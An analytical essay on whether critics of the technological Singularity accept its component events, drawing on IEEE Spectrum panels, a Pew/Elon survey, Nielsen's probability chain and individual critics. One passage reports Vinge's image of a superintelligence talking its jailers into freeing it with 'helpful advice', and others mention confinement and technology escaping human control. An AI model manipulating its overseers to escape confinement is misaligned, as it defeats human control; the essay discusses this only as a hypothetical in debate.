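# Do critics of the Singularity accept its main events? What surveys and statements of researchers and technologists show

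## The claim, and the separate events inside the word Singularity

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. The word comes from mathematics, where the function 1/x has a singularity at zero because its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Astrophysicists later borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam, another mathematician, recalled a conversation with him about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a singularity, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

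The Singularity has drawn a good deal of scorn, and some of its supporters reply that even the people who reject it accept its core events, such as machines that match people and then improve themselves quickly. On this account, critics dispute only when these events will happen or whether anyone should want them. If the supporters are right, the two sides hardly disagree about the facts, apart from timing. Their claim is about what people believe, so it can be tested with evidence. For instance, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum put the question to a panel of technologists in 2008, and survey researchers have since asked thousands of AI specialists about parts of it.

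Some cases do fit the claim. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) recalls a 2003 conference on the future of life where almost every speaker projected the last fifty years onto the next fifty. He writes that he and the computer scientist Bill Joy were almost the only ones to account for exponential change, though they disagreed about what it would mean. Joy had warned in print that such technologies might do away with people. Another case comes from an online collection of comments on Vinge's Singularity. One contributor places the idea in a long line of hopes for salvation, which often come with contempt for ordinary society, but still professes belief in the "high likelihood" of a singularity, because weapons of mass destruction keep spreading and the alternative is too awful to accept. This contributor does accept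 the event, though the comment reads more like a hope than a forecast.

Advocates also reach the claim by rebutting objections. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* considers the point that the human brain uses far less energy than computer chips do. It argues that this does not make artificial general intelligence (a system with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks) impossible, since engineers may learn how the brain uses so little energy. That is a fair reply, but an objection that fails to prove impossibility can still be a good reason for a low probability, and a critic who concedes that something is possible has not agreed that it will happen.

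### What Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each meant

The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" without using the word Singularity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. People would need to invent nothing more, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century. He expected it to change society in unimaginable ways, according to the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He wanted the machine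 built early because, he wrote, human survival depended on it.

Three years before that, Good (1962) had described an explosion that starts with a less capable machine, one around the top of the human range rather than far beyond every human mind. Builders would first make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach a baby's, and then a little more to reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively.

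Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, listed four routes to it: computers that become aware, computer networks that become aware together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. The last two put the new intelligence in people, so Vinge's Singularity is broader than powerful AI, and someone could accept it while denying that a machine will ever think. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes and did not think it was necessarily the scariest.

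For Kurzweil, the Singularity is a period in which technology changes so rapidly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expects it to result from a long exponential trend in information technology and to culminate in people merging with their machines. He notes that growth rates will stay finite, though they will look like a rupture to an unenhanced human. He calls the epoch neither utopian nor dystopian. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person, by the end of the 2020s, but he did not count that as the Singularity. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, he does not expect the Singularity in the early 2030s either. He places it in the mid-2040s, when he expects each year's new computing capacity to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence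 today.

Later usage changed again. According to the think tank IEET, the organisers of the Singularity Summit, a conference series, described the Singularity as an "event horizon" in predictability, past which present models of the future may become unreliable. Good had mentioned this unpredictability as a consequence, but the organisers made it the definition.

### Four events

A person who says "I don't believe in the Singularity" could therefore be rejecting a design loop, a superhuman mind, an exponential curve or a limit on forecasting. It helps to pull the events apart:

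1. Machines match people in intellectual ability.
2. Machines greatly surpass people.
3. Machines improve themselves, or design their successors, in a way that makes progress very fast.
4. Human affairs change beyond what anyone beforehand could predict.

Even these are loosely defined. Survey designers use definitions of matching people that vary considerably in how much they demand, and surpassing people can also mean different things. Good described a machine that outdoes any single person. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who treat human-level AI, the explosion after it and the consequences as separate questions, describe systems that far surpass biological humanity as a whole, which is much harder than outdoing the cleverest individual.

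Vinge wrote that if people can build a machine equivalent to a human, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards. He also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that differs in quality. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life, and clearly doubted it. A critic could use the same example to accept weak superhumanity while rejecting the strong kind.

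Even if machines surpass people, explosive progress requires an extra premise about the returns to further improvement. Good's argument gives a reason to think that a better machine could design a still better one, but not how much better it would be or how long the work would take. Suppose the first round of redesign takes two years and every later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then last 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and any number of them takes less than four years in total. Now suppose each round takes twice as long as the last, because the easy improvements were made first. The first four rounds then last 2, 4, 8 and 16 years, or thirty years in total. Both cases are recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which help in turn), but only the accelerating one is an intelligence explosion.

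Some people also accept that superhuman intelligence is coming but dispute what would follow from it. Vinge reports that Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming soon and that they threatened the human status quo, but argued that people could confine them and use their results safely. Vinge replied by comparing such an intelligence to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and sooner or later gives them "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. Others expect human affairs to be transformed without superhuman intelligence. On Vinge's reading, von Neumann thought ordinary technical progress would change human affairs past recognition.

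### Five attitudes

Granting an event can mean several things, and five of them matter here. A person may think the event

- is possible,
- will happen some day,
- will happen by a given date,
- will happen fast, in months or a few years rather than over generations,
- is welcome.

Anyone who accepts a date for the event must also accept that it is possible and that it will happen. The reverse inferences need further argument. Vinge argued explicitly that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation gives such an advantage that a ban only lets somebody else make the advance first. A reader who thinks governments could enforce a ban can accept that the Singularity is possible without accepting that it will happen. People can combine these claims with almost any view of how fast it would happen and whether it would be welcome. Good accepted all of the claims for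 his intelligence explosion, and Vinge accepted all except that the event would be welcome.

People who agree that machines could think can still disagree widely about when they will. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological hardware, and most thought computers were ten to forty years away from matching the brain's raw power. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute so much that the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this second minority was right, there might never be a Singularity.

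Some researchers who decline to give a date for human-level AI may well accept that it will arrive some day, but have no view on whether it will arrive by 2045. Their refusal is easy to misread as denial or quiet agreement. *The Singularity Is Far*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, explains why researchers learn to hedge when asked how long human-level AI will take. Aaronson observes that people have sometimes solved the hardest problems, but even the greatest of their predecessors could say almost nothing useful about how far off the solution was.

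Four events and five attitudes make twenty separate judgements, and a quotation from a critic usually settles one or two. Concession without endorsement means granting that an event is possible or likely while rejecting its proposed date, its speed, its desirability or the word Singularity itself. A critic who grants that machines might match people one day concedes very little. For only dates and values to remain in dispute, critics would have to concede far more. They would have to expect machines to match people, then surpass them, then set off very fast progress, and disagree with Kurzweil only about when this will happen or whether it is desirable.

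### Multiplying along the chain

There is also a purely arithmetical way to agree with every step and reject the conclusion. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, condensed Vinge's story into three events. A: within a hundred years, people build computers of at least human intelligence. B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence until they far exceed people. C: this transforms the world beyond recognition. If C can happen only after B, and B only after A, then

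p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B).

Here "p(B given A)" means the probability of B, assuming A has already happened. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, asked what range of values a reasonable person could defend, rather than arguing for particular ones. His main worry was overconfidence. He cites a 1960 experiment in which people who felt completely certain that they could spell a word got it right only 80 percent of the time. He argued that putting p(A) at 0.01 would require an insight into human thought that nobody yet has, while putting it at 0.99 would require ruling out both unknown obstacles and the few percent chance that civilisation suffers a major setback within the century. He reasoned similarly about self-improvement. His extreme and moderate figures work out as follows.

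| | Extreme sceptic | Moderate, low end | Moderate, high end | Extreme enthusiast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| p(B given A) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| p(C given B) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| p(C) | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.512 | 0.729 |

So the sceptic ends at one chance in 500 and the enthusiast at a little over 70 percent. Nielsen concluded that anyone who calls the Singularity nonsense should give a careful argument for that view. The table also shows how a critic can consistently accept each step as likely and still doubt the Singularity. Someone who gives each of the three steps a probability of 0.7 thinks that each will probably hold. But the product is 0.343, so the same person thinks that the Singularity probably will not happen within the century. Even the first two steps together have a probability of only 0.49.

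Nielsen's readers attacked the method in the comments. One complained that the number of steps is arbitrary. If a step is added between B and C, that the machines care about the physical world at all, and both halves are given the range 0.2 to 0.9, then p(C given B) falls to between 0.04 and 0.81. Nielsen replied that the finer steps have to multiply back to the same number, and used another link as an example. If four intermediate steps at 0.5 each stand between building human-level machines and letting them run freely, the product is one sixteenth, which makes it more than 93 percent likely that their makers keep them locked up. Technologies have almost never stayed locked up for long, so he concluded that the 0.5s must be too low. He is right that the finer steps must give the same product, but the objection is still partly right, because Nielsen set his own lower bounds by judgement,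 and a person who cut the story into five pieces might have reached a much lower overall probability that felt equally reasonable.

Another reader pointed out that C may not need B. Human-level software that people can copy at will and run at high speed might transform the economy without becoming smarter than its makers. In that case, the full probability of C is higher than the product, which counts only the futures that include B. A more basic limit is that Nielsen polled nobody, so his ranges describe what he would regard as reasonable rather than what critics believe.

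### A share of people is not a probability

Nielsen's numbers are one person's degrees of belief. Reports on expert opinion often give the share of experts who hold a view instead. Suppose that 60 experts out of 100 give human-level machines a 55 percent chance this century and the other 40 give them 5 percent. A journalist can truthfully write that 60 percent of the experts think such machines more likely than not, although the group's average probability is 35 percent. If all 100 experts said 45 percent, none of them would think the machines more likely than not, but the average would be ten points higher.

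A vaguer question widens the gap. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016) argues that even a small chance of a singularity deserves serious thought because the possible benefits and dangers are so large. An expert who puts the chance at 5 percent can agree with him, and would then be counted with Kurzweil in a poll that asks who takes the Singularity seriously.

The shares of people who expect each event also can't be multiplied the way conditional probabilities can. If 70 percent of a group expects machines to match people and 70 percent expects very fast self-improvement, the proportion that expects both could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. Multiplying gives 49 percent, which is correct only if the answers to the two questions are independent. To learn how many people accept the whole chain, a researcher has to look at each respondent's answers together.

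## Early panels and polls of technologists, 2006 to 2017

IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 panel, "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity", allows that kind of check on a small scale, because the magazine printed each person's answers separately. The editors asked ten well-known people whether and when the Singularity would happen and whether machines would become conscious, and invited comments. The panel was part of a special report on the Singularity. An abridged copy of that report, *The Singularity* by Zorpette and Horgan (2008), reproduces comments from all ten.

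Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, was the most emphatic, answering "Never, ever" when the editors asked him for the date of the Singularity. He said that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible, and recalled the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars predicted in his childhood, none of which arrived. He added that processing power alone does not solve every problem. T.J. Rodgers, who founded the chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, didn't believe in technological singularities either. He compared them to extraterrestrial life, which he thought people would have seen by now if it existed. The comparison is weak because few people claim that the Singularity has already happened.

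Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, gave his name to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He called himself a skeptic and thought the Singularity unlikely, "at least for a long time", though he admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way. He pointed out that people do more than think. They also use their fingers, for example, and he could not see how machines would match people overall, even if they surpassed them intellectually.

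Two other doubters conceded more. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who models mental processes on computers, said the Singularity might happen someday but doubted it would come in the next couple of centuries, because life and intelligence are far more complex than its supporters seem to believe. If it did come, he said, humans would no longer be the highest form of sentient being on the planet. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later a company that builds computer memory modelled on the human neocortex, expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, perhaps quickly. But he said the Singularity will never happen if it means that machines design machines and become extremely intelligent in a short time.

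Hawkins argued that exponential growth always meets limits, because it consumes matter, energy and time exponentially. He also argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, so a bigger brain or a better algorithm is not enough. The first argument shows only that growth must stop somewhere, which Kurzweil also accepts, and the stopping point could be far above human ability. The second is a more serious objection to an intelligence explosion, because each new machine would need time to learn before it could design a better one.

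The rest were friendlier to the idea. John Casti, who builds computer simulations of complex human systems, considered it scientifically and philosophically sound and thought the only real issue was when it would happen. He expected it to end the supremacy of *Homo sapiens*. Gordon Bell, a computer designer at Microsoft Research, defined the Singularity as the point when computers know everything people know and solve problems better. He "basically" supported the notion but had trouble seeing the steps by which exponential growth would take over. Jim Fruchterman, an engineer and social entrepreneur, found the theory plausible in the sense that the rate of technological change will shift. Eric Hahn, a software investor, called machine intelligence one of the great remaining problems in computer science but thought better health and education for existing people would matter more. Esther Dyson,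 an investor and commentator, was interested in a singularity that would come from biology. *The Singularity*, a blog post from May 2008, records that only Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman expected the event within 70 years.

The editors regarded machine consciousness as central to every version of the Singularity, but it is not one of the four events. Of those who commented, only Hawkins predicted it outright, saying that some machines will be self-aware, though Hofstadter implied it by referring to sentient beings. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, writing in the same special report, expected people to build a conscious machine eventually. On their theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information as a whole, and even a single light sensor scores one bit. They argued that a conscious machine would not need language, long-term memory or attention. Someone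 could therefore accept that a machine will be conscious without accepting that it will be cleverer than a person.

### Coding the ten answers

The number of the ten who accepted each event depends heavily on how much a reader infers from their statements. Under a strict rule, a person counts as accepting or denying an event only if they say outright that it will or will not happen. Anyone who says that machines will surpass people also counts as accepting that machines will match them.

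Under a loose rule, we can infer a person's views on the four events from their view of the Singularity as a whole. If they accept the Singularity, we count them as accepting all four events, except any they doubt, which we count as denied. We count "might happen someday" as acceptance. If they reject the Singularity, we count them as denying very fast self-improvement and unpredictable change, the two events that distinguish it from ordinary progress in AI. This last inference is shaky, because a person can reject the Singularity by rejecting any one part of it.

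In the table, the strict mark comes first and the loose mark second. A single word means that both rules give the same result.

| Respondent | The Singularity itself | Machines match people | Machines surpass people | Very fast self-improvement | Change beyond prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Might happen, but not for centuries | silent / granted | silent / granted | silent / granted | silent / granted |
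| Hawkins | Denied | granted | granted | denied | silent / denied |
| Casti | Accepted, within 70 years | granted | granted | silent / granted | silent / granted |
| Rodgers | Denied | silent | silent | silent / denied | silent / denied |
| Hahn | Accepted, within 70 years | silent / granted | silent / granted | silent / granted | silent / granted |
| Bell | Broadly accepted | granted | granted | silent / denied | silent / granted |
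| Pinker | Denied ("Never, ever") | silent | silent | silent / denied | silent / denied |
| Moore | Unlikely, at least for a long time | silent / granted | silent / granted | silent / denied | silent / denied |
| Fruchterman | Accepted, within 70 years | silent / granted | silent / granted | silent / granted | silent / granted |
| Dyson | Expected from biology | silent | silent | silent | silent / granted |

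Some of these marks are open to argument. Casti spoke of humans losing their place as the dominant species, and a very strict coder could object that dominance is not the same as intelligence. Moore gets his loose concessions from the words "even if", which don't commit him to anything. Fruchterman expected a major shift in the rate of change but did not say that self-improving machines would cause it, so the strict rule leaves him silent. The totals are:

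| Event | Strict: granted | Strict: denied | Strict: silent | Loose: granted | Loose: denied | Loose: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines match people | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Machines surpass people | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Very fast self-improvement | 0 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Change beyond prediction | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| All marks | 6 | 1 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 7 |

Applying the loose rule instead of the strict one to the same answers raises the number of concessions from 6 to 24, and the number of people who grant all four events from zero to four. The counts differ mainly because the editors asked about the Singularity as a package, and most respondents answered in a few sentences without separating its parts. Thirty-three of the forty marks under the strict rule are silences, so the total depends largely on how many of them a writer counts as consent.

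Because the claim is about critics, only the five panelists who doubted or rejected the Singularity are relevant: Hofstadter, Hawkins, Rodgers, Pinker and Moore. Under the strict rule, only Hawkins counts as accepting that machines will match and surpass people. The loose rule adds Hofstadter and Moore. Even under the loose rule, only Hofstadter counts as accepting very fast self-improvement, based on one statement qualified by "might".

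Hofstadter is therefore the one critic who fits the supporters' description reasonably well, since he disagrees mostly about the date. Hawkins fits only half of it. He accepts superhuman machines and allows that they might come quickly, but he disagrees with Kurzweil about how they would behave. Pinker and Rodgers accept none of the events, and Pinker answered "never" rather than giving a late date.

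A panel like this can show what some well-informed people believe and why. Hawkins, for example, works on brain-like computing and expects superhuman machines but rejects an intelligence explosion. His answer doesn't tell us how common that view is. The editors picked the ten panelists for their prominence, six had founded or invested in companies, and few worked on artificial intelligence. With only ten people, swapping two could change a result by as much as 20 percentage points. Even in a random sample of ten, a count of three would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent.

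### The dissenting essays of 2008

The special report also contained longer attacks on the Singularity, with different targets. In *Waiting for the Rapture*, the essay that introduced the issue, IEEE Spectrum editor Glenn Zorpette mocked the hope of uploading one's mind into a computer and living indefinitely, which is part of Kurzweil's vision but not one of the four events. Yet he described the brain as a very powerful and odd computer, and he accepted that a machine could reproduce all its functions, including consciousness, and that this was "a matter of time". He objected that a computer that becomes conscious in 400 years is no use to somebody who wants to escape death, and that a timetable of 25 years grossly overestimates how fast technology progresses.

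Zorpette is a good example for the supporters because he accepts an event and disputes its date, though the event he accepts is at most that machines will match people. He describes how superintelligent machines are supposed to produce smarter ones within weeks or days, but never says whether he thinks they would.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, attacked the evidence for accelerating progress. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, apart from computing and reproductive medicine. In his view, the productivity curves that rise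 steeply after 1750 reflect the spread of capitalism, and economic growth is not the same as technological progress.

Nordmann also objected to extending a trend from one field to another. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Some enthusiasts projected that these interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. He replied that a person has to concentrate hard to send each bit, a limit that the projection leaves out. To remove that limit, researchers would need to know far more about how thoughts correspond to brain processes.

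This is a good argument against Kurzweil's method, and it weakens one reason for expecting machines to match people soon. It is less effective against Good's version. TomC, a reader, commented under the essay that a history of acceleration supports the case for the Singularity but isn't necessary for it. He thought the main question was whether people could muster enough processing power to produce a self-improving AI. Good's machine could design a better one even if technology had advanced at a steady pace until then, and Nordmann doesn't explain why it couldn't.

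In *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, the physicist Richard Jones (2008) criticised ideas about molecular nanotechnology, which its advocates expected to end scarcity and death by building things atom by atom. Many enthusiasts hoped such hardware would rebuild the human body. An IBM researcher had written the company's logo in xenon atoms in 1989, but Jones compared the gap between this kind of work and the Singularity's vision to the gap between a horse and buggy and interplanetary travel. He expected medical nanorobots to be more biological than robotic. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, whose ideas he had criticised, replied, and he answered their technical points in *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*. If Jones is right, people will wait much longer to merge with their machines, or may never do so. But software that improves software needs no nanorobots, so a reader can accept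 his whole case and still expect an intelligence explosion.

John Horgan, a science journalist, came closest to disputing the first event. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, he argued that the brain is too complex for anyone to replicate in a computer "anytime soon". One common estimate gives the brain a quadrillion connections, each handling about ten signals a second, for a total of ten quadrillion operations a second. Horgan noted that supercomputers would pass that figure within a decade on current trends. But the neurobiologist Steven Rose told him that the brain probably also computes at scales above and below the single neuron, so its true power might be many orders of magnitude greater. Neuroscientists also did not know how neurons encode information. Like Zorpette, Horgan gave reasons to expect a long wait but largely did not address the later events.

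### The Pew and Elon survey of 2006

Two years before the magazine's panel, researchers at the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University asked a much larger group about technology escaping human control. *The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) reports how 742 people responded to seven scenarios about 2020. The researchers started with about 200 internet experts named in documents from the early 1990s, let participants invite colleagues, and also wrote to members of organisations such as the Internet Society. More than half of the respondents had been online before 1993, and about a quarter lived outside North America. Bell and Dyson, who later sat on the 2008 panel, both took part. Because people recruited one another and chose whether to answer, Anderson and Rainie calculated no margin of error and warned that the results describe only the experts who completed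 the survey.

To agree with the scenario on autonomous technology, a respondent had to accept all of the following about 2020:

- Software agents and distributed control have cut people completely out of some key activities, such as surveillance and security.
- This technology is beyond human control.
- It creates dangers and dependencies.
- Nobody recognises them until it is "impossible to reverse them".
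- Change continues to accelerate along a "J-curve".

Forty-two percent agreed, 54 percent disagreed and 4 percent gave no answer. The disagreement is hard to interpret, because a person could reject the scenario over any one of its parts. Probabilities also multiply here, as in Nielsen's chain, so someone who gives each of the five parts an 85 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives the whole scenario only about 44 percent. Anderson and Rainie deliberately put several ideas into each scenario to start a discussion, and they say many answers were a qualified yes or no.

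The public summary left out this qualification. Elon University's news release, *The Future of the Internet II* (2006), reported that 54 percent of respondents expected autonomous technology to stay under human control until 2020 and that it "does not raise concern". Yet the release also mentioned that many who rejected the scenario were worried about the people who would control the technology. It also listed machines operating beyond human control among the themes of the predictions, so either side could have quoted it.

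In its chapter on this scenario, Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* reports that the designers of networks and systems who gave written answers generally expected people to keep control of what they build. Fred Baker, who chaired the Internet Society's board, wrote that no computer is completely out of control until it can stop someone from pulling its plug. Many engineers and computer scientists objected to the word "impossible". Seth Finkelstein, a programmer, called the scenario "the AI bogeyman" and said it is always around 20 years away.

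People who agreed tended to cite growing complexity and shrinking oversight. The writer Howard Rheingold pointed to power grids, which were already too complex to control predictably at all times and sometimes failed catastrophically. Others feared surveillance. Marc Rotenberg, who directed a privacy organisation, thought society was building surveillance systems that it would lose control of. None of these problems requires a machine as intelligent as a person, or one that redesigns itself.

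The split between the 42 percent who agreed and the 54 percent who disagreed therefore does not measure support for the Singularity. Kurzweil placed the event in the 2040s, so someone who shared his view could have rejected a scenario set in 2020. Few respondents mentioned the Singularity, and most of those who did expected it long after 2020, if ever. Paul Saffo, a forecaster, described something close to it. He feared that some time after 2020 machines would become intelligent, evolve rapidly and treat people as pets.

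### The 2017 panel

For its June 2017 issue, IEEE Spectrum asked another panel of ten directly about human-level machines. The main question in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) was "When will we have computers as capable as the brain?" Respondents who disagreed with the question's premise that such computers would come had to reject the question, whereas the 2008 panel could answer "never".

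The replies covered several centuries, and Crowder (2017) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the panel's beliefs "come in all over the lot". Kurzweil expected computers to match people by 2029 in the areas where people were still ahead, and then quickly exceed them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote a book on superintelligence, found human-level AI credible within a few decades but stressed the uncertainty in both directions. The economist Robin Hanson expected it within a century or so if engineers managed to emulate brains in software, and in two to four centuries if they didn't. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, thought it was well over 100 years away, and maybe many hundreds.

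This spread arose partly because the respondents answered different questions. Brooks rewrote his to ask when machines would be recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as humans. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, said that computers already beat brains at arithmetic and memory, but he estimated that it would take 20 to 50 years for machines to read and reason about new situations as fluently as people. Ruchir Puri of IBM gave no date and said that machines might lack traits such as empathy and ingenuity for a long time.

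Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directed a Swiss AI laboratory, answered "soon", but he was estimating hardware. He said computing had become ten times cheaper every five years for 75 years, which means the same money bought a million billion times more computing. At that rate, fifty years after a cheap device equals one brain, a device at the same price would equal ten billion. This trend doesn't show when anyone will know how to program such a device, and Bostrom considered progress in algorithms harder to predict than progress in hardware.

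Nobody quoted here answered "never" in 2017. The loaded wording of the question may have hidden less disagreement than the change of subject since 2008 did. The 2008 question was open, yet nobody explicitly denied that machines would match people. The denials that year concerned the Singularity as a whole or, in Hawkins's case, runaway growth, and the main question in 2017 covered neither. The editors also chose different people. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Brooks were already known for their opinions about the future of AI, so a wide spread of dates was to be expected.

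Some panelists addressed the later events when asked how brainlike computers would change the world and whether they had qualms. Hanson thought that computers as capable as brains would replace them in almost all jobs, and that the economy might then double every month. His argument relies on factories making cheap computers quickly and does not require machines that redesign themselves. Brooks agreed with the fourth event, that the world would become impossible to predict, but his reason did not involve superhuman minds. He said that human-level machines were more than a century off, so nobody could know what sort of world they would enter.

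Brooks had also contributed an essay to the 2008 issue. He listed four abilities that a true artificial general intelligence would need, from the object recognition of a two-year-old to the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and thought building one might take 10 years or 100. By 2017 his minimum was more than a century, but that estimate was for an adult human mind, including consciousness, so the two figures do not prove that he had become more pessimistic. In both years he expected human-level machines to arrive. In 2008 he expected them to develop gradually, one generation after another, while people added machine parts to their bodies and stayed a step ahead.

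## What individual critics grant and what they deny

Critics who have written essays or given long interviews are easier to classify than the magazine's panelists. Some fear the outcome, some doubt the predicted date, and some think today's methods will not lead to a human-level mind. Others expect very capable machines but no intelligence explosion, and a few deny that any machine will match a person. The supporters' claim that critics accept the Singularity's main events is fairly accurate for the first two groups but false for the last.

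### Critics who fear the outcome

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, accepted much of what Kurzweil expected and found it deeply troubling. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) writes that a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998 unsettled him. Until then sentient robots had seemed to him like science fiction, and he had expected chips to reach physical limits around 2010. New work on molecular electronics persuaded him that progress could continue for another thirty years, which would make machines in 2030 a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He concluded that an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030, and that it was "only a small step" from there to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself.

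Joy grants that the first event is possible and even gives a date. He supports the rest less than he appears to, because his central fear is self-replication. He wrote that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. But a population of robots can grow explosively without any of them being cleverer than the last. He also proposed "relinquishment," in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, much as the United States gave up biological weapons. He hoped this would work, so he did not regard the event as inevitable. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to his article, dismissed the proposal as unrealistic.

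Joy also put Kurzweil's scenario to his friend Danny Hillis, who cofounded Thinking Machines. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He seemed content with the outcome but did not expect it to come suddenly.

Douglas Hofstadter objected to both the Singularity's outcome and its predicted date. He told IEEE Spectrum that it might happen, though probably not for centuries. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes another interview from that year, in which he said that a world with AI would be "too alien" for him and that he preferred computers to stay very stupid. He thought that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, it would certainly mean the end of human life. By a 2023 interview he had largely dropped his objection to the date but not to the outcome, saying that large language models had shaken his core beliefs and that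 he now feared machines would soon eclipse people.

### Critics who doubt the date

Paul Allen, a cofounder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They defined the singularity as a tipping point after which ever smarter machines surpass all human capabilities. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their main concession, that this "might one day occur". But they expected it to take a very long time.

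AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To write that software, people would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a way to build an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought such an understanding was unlikely by 2045, because neuroscientists had only begun to understand the brain and would have to progress far faster. They also expected a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, so progress slows.

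Engineers have since mostly built AI from scratch, training large neural networks on data without any detailed theory of human thought. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that leading models were beginning to automate research and make original discoveries, although people still chose the goals and checked the results, and nobody had achieved full recursive self-improvement. This makes the argument from brain science much less persuasive than it was in 2011. Allen and Greaves could still be right about the date, since there may be other reasons for a long wait.

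Scott Aaronson's position is nearly the opposite of Joy's. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he shares Kurzweil's values but rejects his forecast. He would rid the world of disease and death after about five seconds' hesitation, and he sees nothing wrong with using technology to overcome nature. But he is not convinced that the Singularity will come before 2045, or even before 2300. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI will take many more centuries or millennia, though he allows for surprises.

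One of Aaronson's reasons is that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal. Another is that when he programmed robots for a football competition as a student, he learned a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance for knowledge. He argued that people who don't know how to build something will feel that it is far away, and that atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was five years off. This argument supports a wide range of dates rather than an early one. Aaronson wrote the post in 2008 and later spent two years working on AI safety at OpenAI, so his guess should not be taken as his present opinion.

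He also has trouble with one of the predicted events, the arrival of machines as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He compares minds with computers, which above a fairly low threshold can all simulate one another, only faster or slower. If minds are similar, a being that thinks ten thousand times faster than a person would be impressive, but people could still understand its history by playing it in extreme slow motion. This amounts to accepting what Vinge called weak superhumanity and doubting the strong kind. A commenter under Slashdot's item on Hofstadter went further, predicting that people will build machines that understand as well as they do but that nothing can understand much better, because "we are as smart as it gets".

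The comparison is incomplete because a person can carry out the steps of a program without understanding it. Someone with enough patience and paper could work through every calculation in a chess program and still not know why it sacrificed a bishop.

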